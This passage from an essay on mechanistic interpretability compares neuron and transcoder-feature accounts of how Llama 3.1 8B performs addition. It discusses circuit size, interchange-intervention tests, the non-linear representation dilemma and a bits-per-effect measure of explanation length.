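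The accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different words. A neuron with the heuristic "the result ends in 2" could be one member of the period-10 group. Arora and colleagues found neurons for the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and note that Nikankin and colleagues had found the same kinds of neuron. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into algorithm and heuristics camps, but part of the disagreement is over whether to list what each neuron does or state a formula that covers the list.

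The rules also differ in size. Specifying a range of results between 0 and 1,000 requires two endpoints, or about 19 bits. Specifying a divisor between 2 and 10 and a remainder requires choosing from 54 possibilities, or about 6 bits. Each counts as one heuristic. The statement that six groups of neurons add vectors on six circles could count as one rule, six or 28, and it means little to a reader who doesn't know trigonometry.

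The underlying question is whether the model will add correctly when the numbers are unlike those it saw in training. A true algorithm should work on such numbers, but a collection of heuristics may not. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether wrong answers came from a shortage of heuristics. Prompts that the model got wrong had more heuristic neurons associated with them than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. Tests like this bear more directly on how the model will handle unfamiliar numbers than counting the rules in each account, which doesn't address that question.

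### The same step in learned features

The addition step also lets us change the vocabulary while keeping the behaviour and the layer fixed. Feucht and colleagues found a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream that carries the sum, then chose the 28 neurons whose output vectors have more than 40% of their length inside it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies the same test to the features of three transcoders for layer 18. The test selects 48 of 32,768 features in the first, 87 of 131,072 in the second, and 50 of 262,144 in the third, which was trained with a different method, so the number selected doesn't rise steadily with dictionary size.

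Removing the contributions of all 87 features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while zeroing the 28 neurons lowered it slightly more, to 23.6%. The learned features therefore capture most of the same mechanism, but with about three times as many units.

Of the 87 features, 63 closely match neurons. Removing only those left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both sets lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter once the 63 are gone. Addition therefore appears to depend on 63 features if the two sets are tested separately, but on 87 if they are tested together.

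### Which inputs the rules have to cover

A description can always get shorter if it has to cover less. For a single prompt, the shortest description of a model is its answer to that prompt. Researchers who describe a circuit for one type of sentence make this narrow scope explicit. The scope is easier to overlook when researchers describe a result as being about "the model".

Feucht and colleagues' own figures show the effect. They applied their selection test separately to four tasks, which involve sums of different sizes:

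| Task | Largest sum | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 21 | 15 |
| months | 36 | 16 |
| hours | about 70 | 26 |
| addition | 200 | 28 |

Almost all the neurons selected for the first three tasks are also among the 28, so these are largely parts of one mechanism. Someone who had studied only weekdays would have described it with about half as many neurons. Part of the increase may come from the test, because the part of the stream that carries the answer had eight dimensions for weekdays and months and 16 for hours and addition. The 28 are probably incomplete too. When only these neurons are left on in layer 18, most new errors occur on prompts with two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

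A LessWrong post from November 2026 raises the same issue for surveys of whole models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to Goodfire's reports that neurons are mostly readable and that a model can do without most of its weaker activations. The post argues that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour that nobody expected, so results on familiar text may not carry over to the cases that matter. It lists harder inputs to try:

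- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post reports no experiments, so it gives no reason to think neurons would do worse on these inputs than learned features. Both could get harder to interpret. Dictionaries may also lack features for situations missing from the text they were trained on. Neurons come from the model's own training, which covers more situations, but people still base their descriptions of neurons on the passages they looked at.

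The post also proposes a useful baseline: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Labelling a neuron "requests for dangerous information" adds little if a reader can already see that the prompt is such a request.

### A shorter rule that the network doesn't use

Even when the vocabulary and inputs are fixed, the shorter of two accurate rules may misdescribe how the network computes its answers. When asked what month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B usually answers February. One short rule for predicting this answer is to number the months and add on a circle of 12, so 8 + 6 = 14 becomes 2. The model also represents months in a circle at the token where the month appears. This suggests, but does not establish, that the model moves around the circle in one step.

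Feucht and colleagues found that the model instead adds the numbers with its ordinary base-10 mechanism, getting 14, and then converts 14 to February in later layers. They ran the model on "6+8=" and took the part of its activity that encodes the sum. When they copied this into a prompt about months, the model named February about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

They also copied activity in the other direction, from questions about months into addition prompts. In more than 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. It gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, though both stand for September. In 63% of the cases where the model had answered a question about months wrongly, copying showed that it had still computed the right sum. For example, the activity copied from "twenty months after October" produced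 30.

On ordinary questions that the model gets right, the one-step and two-step descriptions predict the same answers, and the one-step description has fewer rules. Their predictions differ only for interventions and errors. The condition that two descriptions "predict equally well" must therefore include predictions about what happens when someone changes the network's activity.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. Researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how a person will categorise it. Likewise, a unit can predict a model's answer very well without helping to produce it, because it tracks the same thing as the units that do.

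Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song, while birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits that receive signals from it. Ablating a unit in a network similarly measures the unit's own contribution together with the reaction of everything after it, which may include other units taking over its function, as with the neurons that select "an". Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a unit is thought to do, then testing predictions that would fail if it did something else. The swap between sums and months is a test of this kind.

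### When the translation does the work

Testing a proposed algorithm by copying activity between prompts requires a translation between the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm has a variable called "sum", a researcher has to specify which part of the network's activity corresponds to it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm can pass the test if there are no limits on this translation.

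The test runs the network on two inputs and translates its hidden activity into the algorithm's variables. It then replaces one variable with its value from the other input, translates the result back into hidden activity, and lets the network finish. The trial succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. The share of trials that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy.

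The theorem covers any algorithm for a task and any network that meets these assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
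- The network solves the task.

A translator with a complete lookup table roughly illustrates why the result holds. Each hidden state belongs to only one input, so the translator can look up that input and work out all of the algorithm's variables itself. After the replacement, it calculates the new answer and picks a hidden state that makes the network produce it. Because the translator runs the algorithm, the network need not contain any of its steps.

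Sutter and colleagues then checked whether gradient descent can find such translations. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the name based on the order in which the names appear. The team tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using small reversible neural networks as translators. Models with random weights got a perfect score on this test, even though they cannot do the task. The translators also succeeded, though less well, on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

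With linear translations, the score came close to perfect only for a fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. This suggests allowing only simple translations as one reply to the problem. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and assigns a separate set of them to each variable. The next simplest rotates the space first, so that variables can correspond to directions. The dispute over whether to use neurons or learned features is thus partly about which translations to allow. Feucht and colleagues used linear translations limited to 16 dimensions or fewer, which have much less capacity to do the arithmetic themselves.

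Restricting the translation builds in an assumption about how the network stores information. If the network stores something in a more complicated way, the restricted test will miss it. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them to believe in linear storage, but that they can't justify this formally. Their linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map can add something that the network lacks.

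Another reply is to test translations on new material. Sutter and colleagues trained a translator on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names, as a lookup table would be expected to. They also mention methods from earlier research on classifiers trained on hidden activity, including plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring description length. These methods penalize complicated translations but don't forbid them.

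Any count of rules has the same loophole. If the count leaves out the translation, one can choose the algorithm with the fewest rules and put everything else into the translation. Carroll and Parola close a similar loophole in their account of emergence by requiring the map Φ to stay the same over time. Otherwise, one could adjust the map at every step to make any coarse theory fit.

### Where counts still rank explanations

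Counting is still useful for comparing circuits that consist of the same kind of unit and reach the same faithfulness on the same inputs with the same kind of ablation. The smaller circuit leaves a reader with less to study and shows that the larger one contained units that weren't needed. The comparison between two ways of scoring neurons for subject-verb agreement met these conditions, and it clearly showed which method finds better circuits.

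A defender of counting could also argue that the choice of vocabulary matters less than it seems. A standard result in computer science is that switching from one programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the languages. This amount becomes negligible for a large enough body of behaviour. Carroll and Parola similarly hold that how far one can compress a map is an objective property of the map, although no program can calculate it exactly.

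For explanations of single behaviours, however, the fixed amount is often far larger than the descriptions being compared. Translating between a layer's activity and a dictionary requires the dictionary itself, which can take billions of bits, while a list of the neurons in a circuit takes a few hundred. The argument therefore supports comparing total description lengths over a whole model's behaviour, but gives little support to comparing the node counts of two circuits for one kind of sentence.

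Comparing counts of different kinds of units can also be useful if the gap is large and holds up under different choices of method. If one description needs 100 times as many units as another at every level of faithfulness, across several dictionary widths and sets of inputs, the researcher's choices are unlikely to explain the gap. Those choices can easily produce a factor of two or three, such as the difference between 28 neurons and 87 features.

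### Bits for each unit of effect

When the vocabulary can't be held fixed, one alternative is to measure an explanation's length in bits per unit of faithfulness under intervention. This measure counts only effects on the network. The figures for the addition step allow a rough calculation, using lost accuracy in place of faithfulness. Naming 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons takes about 289 bits, and naming 87 of 131,072 features takes about 1,039.

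| Units removed | Bits to name them | Accuracy lost (points) | Bits per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 neurons | 289 | 70.7 | 4.1 |
| 87 features | 1,039 | 63.7 | 16.3 |
| the 63 features that match neurons | 781 | 19.1 | 40.9 |

The features' total is about three times the neurons' total by the simple count and about four times by this measure, even without counting the dictionary. Neurons are therefore the more compact description of this step. But addition in layer 18 is a favourable case for neurons, because researchers chose it after finding a small group of neurons that perform it. The result could easily be reversed for common word pairs, which single features pick out and single neurons don't.

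The measure still depends on choices such as what replaces the removed activity and how to measure the effect. Feucht and colleagues used zero as the replacement, and an average might do less damage. Accuracy stays the same when the model's confidence changes but its top answer doesn't, while KL divergence includes such changes. The bits in the table cover only the names of the units. A full explanation would also have to state what each unit does, and the length of that statement depends on what the reader already knows.

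A ratio also favors small explanations. Naming a single neuron takes about 14 bits, so a neuron whose removal lowered accuracy by four points would score better than all 28 neurons together, even though it explains far less. It is safer to compare the bits needed for the same effect, or to plot the whole curve of effect against bits.

The choice of interventions matters most when judging an explanation. Someone who wants to know how the model adds should swap sums between prompts. Someone who wants to stop it from doing a particular kind of calculation should remove units and check what else breaks. An explanation can do well on one set of interventions and badly on the other, so it helps to fix the set before looking at the results and to include inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. Compact proofs don't require a set of interventions, but they do require a stated distribution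 of inputs and have so far worked only for very small models.

Hu and colleagues suggest also looking for what stays the same across training runs and models, even when individual units change. Feucht and colleagues don't assume that their mechanism exists outside Llama 3.1 8B, and another model could easily use 20 or 60 neurons for the same step. But earlier studies have also found periodic representations of numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, in other language models.
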